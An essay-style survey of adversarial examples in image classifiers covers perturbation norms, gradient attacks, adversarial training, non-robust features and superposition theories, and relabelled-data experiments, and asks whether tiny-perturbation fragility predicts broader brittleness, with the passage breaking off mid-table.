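# Small-Perturbation Fragility as Evidence of Non-Robust Features and General Classifier Brittleness

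## The argument from tiny perturbations to general brittleness

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "panda" or "truck", to a picture. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which developers train on labelled examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers until the network's labels are mostly right. Someone with access to such a network can usually make it mislabel a picture by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Many researchers take this as a sign of a wider weakness that would also cause errors when the weather changes or an opponent repaints a vehicle. It is harder than it looks to tell whether that wider conclusion follows.

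In the best-known example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). The pattern changed the label assigned by GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, from "panda" to "gibbon" (reviewed in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). No pixel value changed by more than about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

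Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had reported the effect a year earlier and named the altered images "adversarial examples". They needed a slow search to find each one, while Goodfellow and colleagues needed only a single calculation. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, finds that the problem still occurs in chatbots that accept images.

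### Features, norms and budgets

A feature is a pattern that a classifier can measure in an image and count for or against a label (formally, any function from images to numbers). Training for accuracy favours whatever predicts the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, point out that it does not favour a tail or a pair of ears over other equally predictive patterns. If a faint texture predicts "cat" equally well, the network will use it.

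"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) is the main source for the distinction between robust and non-robust features, on which the argument depends. A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary data, but a small perturbation can reverse its correlation with the label. A robust feature still predicts the label after the worst perturbation of the permitted size.

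The size of a perturbation is measured with a norm. A colour picture 224 pixels square is a list of 150,528 numbers, and a perturbation is a list of the same length that is added to it. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value among the perturbation's entries. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is ordinary straight-line distance extended to many dimensions. The tester chooses a norm and sets an upper limit on it, called the budget and written epsilon.

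A common perturbation budget is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets an attacker change every value by up to eight steps. Changing every value in a 224×224 image by the full eight steps gives an L2 norm of about 12. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 gives an L2 norm of only 1, but exceeds the L-infinity budget by a factor of about thirty. Because the two norms allow such different changes, a robustness score means little unless the norm and budget are reported with it.

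Changes at 8/255 are not reliably invisible either. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed bird photographs to 330 people and asked whether each one had been tampered with. People spotted the changes at 8/255 more than 80% of the time and almost always missed those at 1/255. They had seen examples of what to look for, so a casual viewer would probably do worse. The changes at 1/255 still cut a network's accuracy from 73.72% on the unaltered birds to 0.15%.

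### How the attack and the defence work

Training relies on a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The same number guides the attack. Calculus gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells the attacker, for every pixel value, whether raising it or lowering it would hurt the network more. Goodfellow and colleagues' method moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

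$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its true label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a stronger version, projected gradient descent. It takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and moves any value outside the budget back within it.

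The danger of these changes comes far more from their direction than from their size. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) explains this using the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all images where the classifier's label changes. The boundary is far from a typical image in most random directions but very close in a few, and attackers use the gradient to find those few.

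Adversarial training turns the attack into a lesson. At each step the developer attacks the network's current version and trains it to label the attacked pictures correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ, within the budget, that does the most damage. The trainer then chooses θ to keep that damage small on average over the data D, which is the outer minimization. In practice nobody solves the inner problem exactly, so the network learns to withstand the attacks that the developer's algorithm happens to find.

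The result is a robust model, as opposed to a standard model trained only for accuracy on ordinary data. Its robust accuracy is the share of pictures it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Redgrave and Czajka's figures for CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnail photographs in ten classes, illustrate the trade-off between robust accuracy and accuracy on unaltered pictures. Their larger standard model scored 93.55% on unaltered pictures and zero under attack at 8/255. After adversarial training, the same design scored 83.85% on unaltered pictures and 45.52% under attack.

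### Four ways a picture of a truck can change

Norm-bounded perturbations are only one kind of change to an input, and much confusion comes from conflating them with the other kinds. Recognising vehicles from the air provides an example of each kind.

HEART's *DoD Tutorial* gives an example of a norm-bounded perturbation. HEART is IBM Research's attack toolkit for military test engineers, and the tutorial runs projected gradient descent, with a budget of 0.03, against an object detector on drone images of streets. The detector then misses many objects and labels some trucks and signs "snowboard". The tutorial uses five images and treats the detector's own earlier output as ground truth, so it shows that the detector can fail but doesn't measure how often.

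A common corruption is a synthetic change made to an existing image without targeting a particular network, such as blurring an aerial photograph of a truck to imitate a poor lens. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes a toolkit, built for a Pentagon programme, that imitates the defects of specific sensors in this way. Corruptions and attacks can overlap. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) presents FogFool, which adds artificial fog to overhead images and searches for the fog pattern most likely to mislead the classifier.

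A natural shift comes from changes in the scene or in how it is photographed, rather than from edits to the image. For example, a drone's classifier trained on images of trucks from directly above might have to identify them at an angle, in another season or through different atmospheric conditions. Viewing angle, atmosphere and the passage of time are persistent problems in overhead imagery.

A physical attack changes the object or the scene itself. The first part of HEART's *DoD Tutorial* gives a hypothetical example of a nearly invisible sticker on a tank that makes a drone's software report the tank as a civilian car. The sticker would have to work across different distances, lighting conditions and cameras, whereas a digital attacker edits the image file directly.

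### The four claims

The inference from tiny perturbations to general brittleness is really four claims, usually made in one breath:

1. Classifiers that are fragile to tiny perturbations rely on non-robust features.
2. People do not use those features.
3. Natural changes in the input, whether corruptions or shifts, break predictions through the same features.
4. Physical attackers exploit the same features.

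The test finds fragility, and reliance on non-robust features is only one possible explanation for it. A network might learn nothing but the outline of a truck and still place its decision boundary too close to the trucks it has seen. Ilyas and colleagues concede in a footnote that fragility can have other sources, and they cite adversarial examples, built by Nakkiran, that exploit no non-robust features. Still, some early evidence suggests that the boundary's placement is not purely accidental. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for one small digit-recognition network and tested them on another with fewer units, which misclassified 20.3% of them. Somewhat stronger random noise caused the second network no errors. The two networks' shared weakness plausibly comes from something both learned from the data.

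The second claim could be false even if the first is true. A bird classifier might depend on faint barring along a wing, which a perturbation of a few steps per pixel could erase or imitate. A birdwatcher uses the same barring but can rely on other features when it disappears. Redgrave and Czajka built a training method around this possibility. It leaves untouched the regions that human annotators marked as belonging to the bird, so that the network can keep brittle but meaningful detail there. Accuracy on unaltered bird images rose to 52.28%, from 34.63% under ordinary adversarial training. However, a rival method with no human markings reached 53.19%, so the result is weak evidence that the human-marked detail was responsible for the gain.

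The third claim can fail even if the first two hold. A vehicle detector might be trained on photographs that nearly always show trucks on roads. It may well use faint patterns that no analyst would recognise, but when it fails on a truck in a field, the reason may still be the missing road. The road is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data without being part of the object. It is also large and visible, so changing each pixel by eight steps will not remove it. If the missing road caused the failure, hardening the detector against tiny perturbations would not fix the problem.

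The fourth claim can fail even if the third holds. Blur and haze might break predictions because they wipe out faint patterns that the network relies on. Printing, distance and the camera may wipe out the same patterns in a sticker, so the attacker may need a large, garish design that fools the network without them.

Claims 3 and 4 also do not depend on claim 2, because a brittle feature that people share would cause failures just as well. Claim 2 is the most important one for deciding whether networks see as people do, but it is nearly irrelevant to forecasting failures.

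### Who makes the inference, and why testers are tempted

The early papers claimed less than readers often think. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that classifiers had built a "Potemkin village", a false front, in place of the true concepts. But they also wrote that it works well on naturally occurring data, which is close to the opposite of claim 3. Mądry and colleagues drew a similar lesson about concepts. Ilyas and colleagues argue for the first two claims and support them with experiments.

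The inference from tiny perturbations to general brittleness appears in advice to people who buy and test systems. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) told Department of Defense evaluators to run worst-case perturbation tests even where they expect no adversary, since the tests may expose weaknesses, and said that models which pass will be less sensitive to noise and harder to fool. It illustrates the point with a single notional curve, not based on measurements, whose horizontal axis can stand for either the size of a perturbation or the distance between training data and field data. The laboratory is more careful in its instructions, where it separates tests for perturbations from tests for data shifts and warns that evaluators may struggle to connect a change in the pixels to anything in the world.

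Criticism of this argument comes largely from researchers who study changes in data more broadly. Most of them accept that classifiers rely on superficial patterns, but they object to treating tiny perturbations as the measure of the problem, because a network can become more robust to such perturbations while becoming less accurate on foggy images.

Military testers may be tempted to use perturbation tests in place of field trials because they are cheaper. A field trial needs vehicles, aircraft, a range and suitable weather, while a perturbation test needs only a copy of the model and some images. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells testers to probe for sensitivity to small input changes, including in systems whose model they cannot examine separately. It also lists that sensitivity among the reasons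 why results from particular tests do not generalise. If small input changes make one test a poor guide to the next, testers need separate evidence that a perturbation score predicts anything beyond the perturbation test itself.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence* reports a notice from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, saying that nobody has demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings. DARPA attributes this to the absence of any known body that assesses deployed military systems for such attacks, so the lack of demonstrations is poor evidence of safety.

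### What would count as evidence

Almost all standard classifiers are fragile to tiny perturbations, and almost all lose accuracy in unfamiliar conditions, so finding both in the same classifier is almost no evidence that the two are linked. Three kinds of finding would be stronger evidence.

One is a shared cause, which an experimenter would test by removing the non-robust features from the training data, or leaving only those features in it, and seeing whether failures under fog or from a new angle change along with failures under attack. This is the most direct test of claims 3 and 4, and the hardest to run, because nobody has a list of the features a network uses.

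Another test is whether protection transfers. If the same features lie behind both kinds of failure, a model trained against tiny perturbations should also be more robust to haze or a sticker. But adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, so a robust model may do badly in haze merely because it does worse everywhere. A positive result can also mislead, because the training may have changed something else about the network that explains the improvement.

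The last is prediction across models, which means measuring the robust accuracy of many classifiers and checking whether the ranking forecasts their accuracy in the field better than their ordinary accuracy does. A tester could rely on this alone, without knowing why it works. But the test can only help the tester choose between models if it gives them different scores. In Redgrave and Czajka's bird experiments, two standard models of different design scored 73.72% and 76.88% on unaltered pictures, and both scored zero at a perturbation budget of 2/255. To tell such models apart, the tester would have to shrink the budget or record how large a perturbation each picture can take before its label changes.

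## Mathematical models of why tiny perturbations work

Claim 1 is that non-robust features cause fragility, and testing it requires an exact definition of a non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues define one for the simplest kind of classifier, which chooses between two labels, y = +1 and y = −1 (for example, truck and frog).

### Useful features and robust features

Since a feature f can be any function from images x to numbers, average brightness counts as one, and so does a weighted sum of pixels that nobody would think of computing. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that multiplying a feature by ten can't make it look better. Its usefulness is its average agreement with the label:

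$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]$$

A feature that tends to be high for trucks and low for frogs has positive usefulness, and one unrelated to the label scores zero. Robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has changed each image, within the budget, to make the agreement as bad as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\, y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

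Here, inf (short for infimum) is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature has a usefulness clearly above zero and a robust usefulness below zero. The definition includes both the norm and the budget, so the same pattern may be robust at a budget of 1/255 and non-robust at 8/255.

A classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and takes the sign of the total. The simplest loss for training it is

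$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[y\Big(b+\sum_f w_f f(x)\Big)\Big] = -b\,\mathbb{E}[y]-\sum_f w_f\,\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]$$

The right-hand side depends on each feature only through its usefulness. No term depends on the effect of a perturbation, so training does not favor a robust feature over an equally useful non-robust one. Practical losses are more complicated, but in standard training they also depend only on the unperturbed images.

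### Ten thousand weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial problem in which the non-robust features are together more useful than the robust one, not just equally useful. Each "image" is a list of numbers, with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature is a random draw from a bell curve with variance 1 and a mean shifted very slightly towards the label.

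Suppose there are 10,000 independent weak features, each with a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single feature matches the label y only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all the features keeps the mean at 0.03y but reduces the standard deviation to 1/√10,000, or 0.01, because independent noise mostly cancels. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

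If an attacker moves every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, the mean of their average goes from 0.03y to −0.03y, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%. Each weak feature normally varies by about 1, so nobody inspecting a single feature would notice the shift. If the attacker instead chose each direction at random, accuracy would barely change, because the moves, like the noise, would mostly cancel in the average.

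Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a formula that shows where the weakness comes from. For a feature that is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights a,

$$\text{robust usefulness}=\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]-\epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The top of the fraction is how far an attacker can push the sum per unit of budget. For an L-infinity budget, that is the total of the weights' absolute values. The bottom is the typical size of the sum on ordinary data. Averaging 10,000 features leaves the attacker's reach at 1, the same as for a single feature, but it cuts the typical size from about 1 to about 0.03. The formula gives these values for the example:

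| Feature | Usefulness | Robust usefulness at a budget of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One weak feature | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of all 10,000 weak features | 0.95 | −0.95 |

A developer who trains only for accuracy will get a classifier that leans on the average.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that, at this budget, any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. This is because an attacked example looks exactly like an ordinary example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such examples make up 5% of the other class. A classifier that errs only 1% of the time must follow the weak features on at least four-fifths of them, so it will also follow the weak features when an attacker has changed them. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. For one standard type of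 linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues also prove that ordinary training produces the fragile solution and adversarial training produces the robust one.

The example was designed to have a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues describe other artificial data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training still produces a fragile one. A classifier can therefore rely on non-robust features even when robustness would not reduce ordinary accuracy.

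To check how well these models match real images, Tsipras and colleagues used linear classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels only faintly correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored them. Ordinary training on the better-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier. They warn, however, that with limited training data some brittle weights could come from noise, in which case the underlying pattern would be fragile but not useful. Goh looked at the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and frogs. The finer-grained directions were less useful and less robust, and no single direction stood out as useful but non-robust. Goh could build such a feature only by combining directions, for example by pooling many weak ones as Tsipras and colleagues do. If real networks use non-robust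 features of this kind, looking for them one at a time may be hopeless.

### When the data and the attacker measure distance differently

Ilyas and colleagues' own model replaces the ten thousand weak features with geometry. Each class is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points, one centred on μ and the other on −μ. The clouds share a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the points spread in each direction. The best classifier for such data is

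$$\text{sign}\big(x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu\big)$$

The inverse covariance matrix divides by the variance, so directions in which the classes vary little get a large weight. This is sensible for ordinary data, because even a small displacement is informative where members of a class hardly differ. But an L2 limit allows an attacker a step of the same length in any direction, and that step moves the classifier's score much further along a low-variance direction. In this model, a non-robust feature is a direction in which a step that is small in L2 norm is large relative to the spread of the data.

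Their Theorem 1 measures the mismatch. The attacker here has no fixed budget and instead pays a penalty for distance at a rate C. The attack then raises the loss of the standard classifier by

$$\text{tr}\Big[\big(I+(C\,\Sigma-I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big]-d$$

where d is the number of dimensions, I is the identity matrix and tr (the trace) adds up the diagonal entries. If Σ is diagonal, a direction with variance σ contributes (Cσ/(Cσ−1))² to the trace.

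With C = 10 in two dimensions, a round cloud with covariance diag(1, 1) contributes (10/9)² in each direction, which leaves an extra loss of about 0.47 after subtracting 2 from the sum. Stretching the cloud to diag(1.8, 0.2) keeps the total variance the same but raises the extra loss to about 3.12, because the wide direction contributes (18/17)², about 1.12, and the thin one contributes 2², or 4. Ilyas and colleagues prove that the round cloud always has the smallest extra loss for a given total variance.

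The jump from 0.47 to 3.12 overstates the difference in vulnerability between the round and stretched clouds, mainly because an attacker penalized for distance moves further when moving is more effective. The typical move is about 0.45 in the stretched cloud and 0.16 in the round one. Holding the average squared move at the round cloud's level reduces the 3.12 to roughly 0.86, which makes the stretched cloud about twice as vulnerable as the round one, rather than nearly seven times. The proof drops constant factors, so these numbers are meaningful only in comparison with each other.

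The loss in Theorem 1 measures how implausible an attacked point looks as a member of its true class. It is not an error rate, and it doesn't depend on the distance between the classes. Calculating error rates requires choosing where to put the class centres. With centres at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the best classifier is right 92.1% of the time for the round clouds and 99.1% for the stretched ones. A worst-case L2 shift of length 1 cuts these figures to 66.1% and 58.8%. As in Tsipras and colleagues' example, the same property that improves accuracy on ordinary data reduces it under attack.

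Theorem 2 describes what adversarial training does about this. The robust classifier learns the true centres but a distorted covariance:

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

As the budget grows, λ falls, which mixes in more of the identity matrix and makes the learned cloud rounder. At λ = 1, the variances 1.8 and 0.2 become about 3.52 and 1.56, so their ratio drops from 9 to about 2.3 and the classifier relies less on the thin direction. Ilyas and colleagues describe this as a prior, a preference that the developer imposes on the features through the choice of norm. Nothing in the data favors L2 over any other norm. If haze or a new camera angle changes images by a large L2 distance, this training has no obvious bearing on those changes.

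### Superposition, or too many features in too little space

A rival to the data-based models above attributes adversarial examples to how a network stores what it has learned. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tentatively proposed this explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and Gorton and Lewis (2025) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that this form of storage may be the main cause.

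Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers called activations. Researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of these activations. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network stores more than n features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Superposition is common at least in the last layer. For example, ResNet-18, a widely used network, computes scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes from 512 activations.

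Overlap causes interference. If feature i is present with strength aᵢ and has direction vᵢ, the network's reading of feature j is

$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is the interference. It is usually small because most features are absent from most images, and the network can learn a threshold that cuts off small readings. An attacker can defeat both protections by activating many features slightly, each in whichever direction raises the target feature's reading. If 99 features each overlap with the target by about 0.2, nudging each of them by 0.05 adds 99 × 0.2 × 0.05, or about 1, to the target's reading, as if the target were fully present. The arithmetic is the same as in Tsipras and colleagues' example, where thousands of negligible shifts also add up. But here the network would be easy to attack even if the 99 features were meaningful ones, such as wheels,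 fur and windows, rather than faint or brittle patterns.

### Tests in toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in small networks that compress a list of features into a narrower layer and then try to reconstruct it. They limited perturbations to a tenth of the average input's length. As the networks began packing features together, which is called superposition, their vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without it, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. More training data would not necessarily help, because superposition can be the best strategy even with unlimited data. However, Elhage and colleagues were "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition matters in practice.

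Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks to reconstruct 100 features through 20 units, using data of varying sparsity (a feature is sparse if it is usually absent). Sparser data led to more superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. In the reverse experiment, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and the standard networks had about twice as much average interference as the robust ones. Sparsity is an imperfect way to control superposition because changing it changes the data as well as the network, though Gorton and Lewis think this should bias the result against their hypothesis. The networks also only reconstruct their inputs, so "vulnerability" here means a larger reconstruction error rather than a misclassification.

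In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used an artificial task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the true label is the class with the most evidence. Because they could recompute the true label after an attack, they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the model's prediction without changing the true label. They calculated the best attack from the overlaps between classes and compared it with the one projected gradient descent found. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random directions score about 0.

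This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network is linear, and the best attack on a linear network follows from its weights whether or not any features overlap. Their other results are stronger evidence. When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the class directions became perpendicular and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not affect that class's inputs. They also explain why attacks transfer from one network to another. On data with independent features, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data forced nearly identical arrangements, 98% transferred.

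### Tests in real networks

Evidence from image classifiers is more indirect, because researchers can't count their features directly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. They expected reconstruction to be easier when there is less superposition. For ResNet-18 models trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust models more accurately. Strong attacks also increased the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Both results fit the theory, but adversarial training may simplify a network's activations in other ways that help an autoencoder just as much.

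Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer inserted just before the class scores. In one example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", consistent with the overlaps between those classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Without the inserted layer, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) compressed the activations into fewer effective dimensions, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

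These experiments pose a problem for the theory. Widening the layer reduced interference between the classes, but according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, the transformers' robustness to attack stayed low and roughly flat. The damage may happen in earlier layers, where Stevinson and colleagues could not measure overlap as directly, or superposition may never have been the main cause in these networks. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

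Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found results that fit the theory even less well. They also used sparse autoencoders, but they counted "effective features" by how evenly activity is spread across the features. Eight equally active features count as eight, but if one dominates, the eight count as little more than one. If superposition causes fragility, adversarial training should lower this count. The count fell by up to 60% in ten-class problems but as much as doubled in two-class problems. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and grew up to fourfold in the deep ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one short of capacity has to drop some. Their count depends heavily on the autoencoder, so their results don't refute Gorton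 and Lewis. But two reasonable measures of superposition can move in opposite directions under the same treatment, so neither is very reliable yet.

The two explanations might also be parts of a single explanation. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a toy network 30 high-amplitude features, called robust, and 70 low-amplitude ones, called non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70, which left fewer features to pack. With the sparsest data, standard training dropped none. The result is unsurprising, though, because the robust features were thirty times as large as the non-robust ones, and the attacker's budget was several times the largest value a non-robust feature could take. The network also had no labels to predict, so "non-robust" here means little more than "small".

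### What the two accounts imply for the four claims

Taken literally, Ilyas and colleagues' definition makes claim 1 almost trivial. A classifier's own score is a function of the image, so it counts as a feature. If the classifier is accurate, its score agrees with the label, and if an attacker can make it confidently wrong on almost every image, the score's robust usefulness is negative. Every accurate and thoroughly fragile classifier then relies on at least one useful, non-robust feature, even if it has learned only the outline of a truck and placed its decision boundary too close to the images. Goh found that, under the same definition, a mixture of a useful, robust feature and a useless, non-robust one can also count as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that their experiments on relabelled images show that such mixtures don't explain their results. They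 are arguing for the stronger claim that the fragile part itself carries information about the label.

Superposition can produce the mixture that Goh describes, a meaningful signal contaminated by interference. A network could then be as fragile as any other even if Claim 1 in the stronger sense is false for it. Different attacks may also work in different ways. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) proposes using an ensemble of models to distinguish attacks that add or remove non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" like those in Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019).

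Neither account includes a model of human vision, so the mathematics provides no evidence for or against claim 2. Tsipras and colleagues argue that people ignore small pixel changes, so they cannot rely on patterns that such changes reverse. This argument is plausible when the pattern is an average over 10,000 faint features. If superposition causes the fragility, however, people and networks might use the same features and differ only in how they store them.

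Claim 3 doesn't follow from either account. In the example with ten thousand weak features, adding independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each weak feature, far more than the attacker's 0.06, still leaves the average right 98.3% of the time. But if the weak correlations exist only where the training photographs were taken, the average is right only half the time in a new place, while the strong feature is still right 95% of the time. The same classifier can therefore be almost unaffected by one natural change and do no better than chance under another, although its accuracy under attack is 0.1% in both cases. (For real classifiers, errors in random noise do give some information about how near the closest error is.) Superposition gives even less reason to expect a link between robustness to attack and robustness to natural changes, because ordinary images rarely activate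 features in the combinations that an attacker would choose. Consistent with this, in the transformers with the inserted layer, accuracy on corrupted images followed ordinary accuracy, while robustness to attack hardly changed.

For claim 4, suppose a sticker covers 5% of the weak features, or 500 of them. To shift the overall average by 0.06, the attacker would have to move each of the 500 by 1.2. That change is no longer small, and it would also reverse the strong feature if the sticker covered it. A physical attacker may therefore exploit brittle features but doesn't need to. Under superposition, a conspicuous patch might work by strongly activating a few features that interfere with the target, but none of these experiments involved a printed object or a camera.

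### Why a good fit is not proof

Gorton and Lewis list six facts about adversarial examples that superposition could explain, including that attacks transfer between networks, that adversarial training lowers accuracy, and that robust models are easier to interpret. Non-robust features also explain these three. Classifiers trained on similar data learn similar brittle patterns, losing those patterns lowers accuracy, and the ones that remain make more sense to people. These three facts therefore don't help us choose between the two accounts. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers another explanation, attributing adversarial examples to the high dimension of the set of images that a network accepts as examples of a class.

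Toy models are also poor evidence about how common a mechanism is, because their designers build the mechanism in. Tsipras and colleagues chose data with something like ten thousand weak features, and Stevinson and colleagues chose a layer too narrow for its classes. Their proofs and experiments show that each condition is enough to make a classifier fragile. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* similarly calls the necessity and prevalence of superposition in deep networks unresolved.

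A decisive experiment would reduce the overlap between features in a real classifier without changing its training data, its features or its ordinary accuracy, and then measure whether attacks get harder. Gorton and Lewis say they have no method for this. Training data are easier to manipulate than the inside of a network, so the most direct tests of claim 1 change the training images instead.

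## Experiments that train on altered or relabelled images

If useful but non-robust features in the training data make classifiers fragile, then changing the data alone should change how fragile they are. A network trained in the ordinary way on images without these features should be fairly robust. If the training images instead have only these features to predict the label, ordinary training should still produce a network that can classify normal photographs. Ilyas and colleagues built training sets to test both predictions.

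### Filtering images through a robust model

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, let alone delete some of them, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust model as a filter. A network computes its class scores from the activations in its last hidden layer, so anything it uses to choose a label has to show up there. For each CIFAR-10 training image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps of gradient descent, bringing the robust model's activations as close as possible to those for x:

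$$\min_{x_r}\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

Here g turns an image into activations, and x_r is the adjusted image, which gets the label of x.

The random starting image strips out the non-robust features. If the robust model ignores some faint texture, the adjustment should leave it unchanged, so x_r keeps the starting image's texture. That image's class is unrelated to the new label, so the texture no longer predicts the label. The method assumes that the adjustment does leave ignored patterns unchanged. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a second set in the same way from a standard model's activations. The control images mostly resemble their starting images, so they look mislabelled to a person.

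They then trained new networks on each set and tested them on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

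The first three rows use the same training method, but only the robustified images produced a network with much robustness. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) use this result in *Discussion and Author Responses* as a counterexample to any theory that attributes fragility to some part of the training method regardless of the data.

Later tests gave less favourable results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks. They measured a robust accuracy of 18.93% at an L2 budget of 0.5, not far below the original 21.85%, but only 12.37% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, by Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, reports a robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255. An adversarially trained network kept 61.6% at 8/255.

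To find out why, Crawford and colleagues filtered the images a second time, using the network that had learned from the robustified set. The results looked like the control images, which suggests that this network was using non-robust features again. A robust feature such as the outline of a wing may consist of many faint patterns, and ordinary training doesn't prevent a network from using those patterns directly. The filter therefore doesn't fully separate the two kinds of feature. The experiment shows that the training data affect fragility but can't show which features are responsible.

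### Relabelling images to match the attack

In the better-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took a standard model and a training image, for example of a truck, and chose another class, such as "frog". They altered the image using 100 steps of projected gradient descent, within an L2 budget of 0.5, to make the model classify it as a frog. They then labelled the altered image "frog".

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this budget allows a change of about 2.3 steps out of 255 per value if the attacker spreads it evenly. The picture still looks like a truck. After Ilyas and colleagues did this to every image, the labels would have looked scrambled to a person viewing the set.

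They made two versions of the training set, one that gives each image a random new class and one that moves every image to the next class in the list, so that cats are labelled "deer" and deer are labelled "dog". They trained a new network from scratch on each version and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels. They repeated the experiment with an L2 budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine animal classes.

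| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
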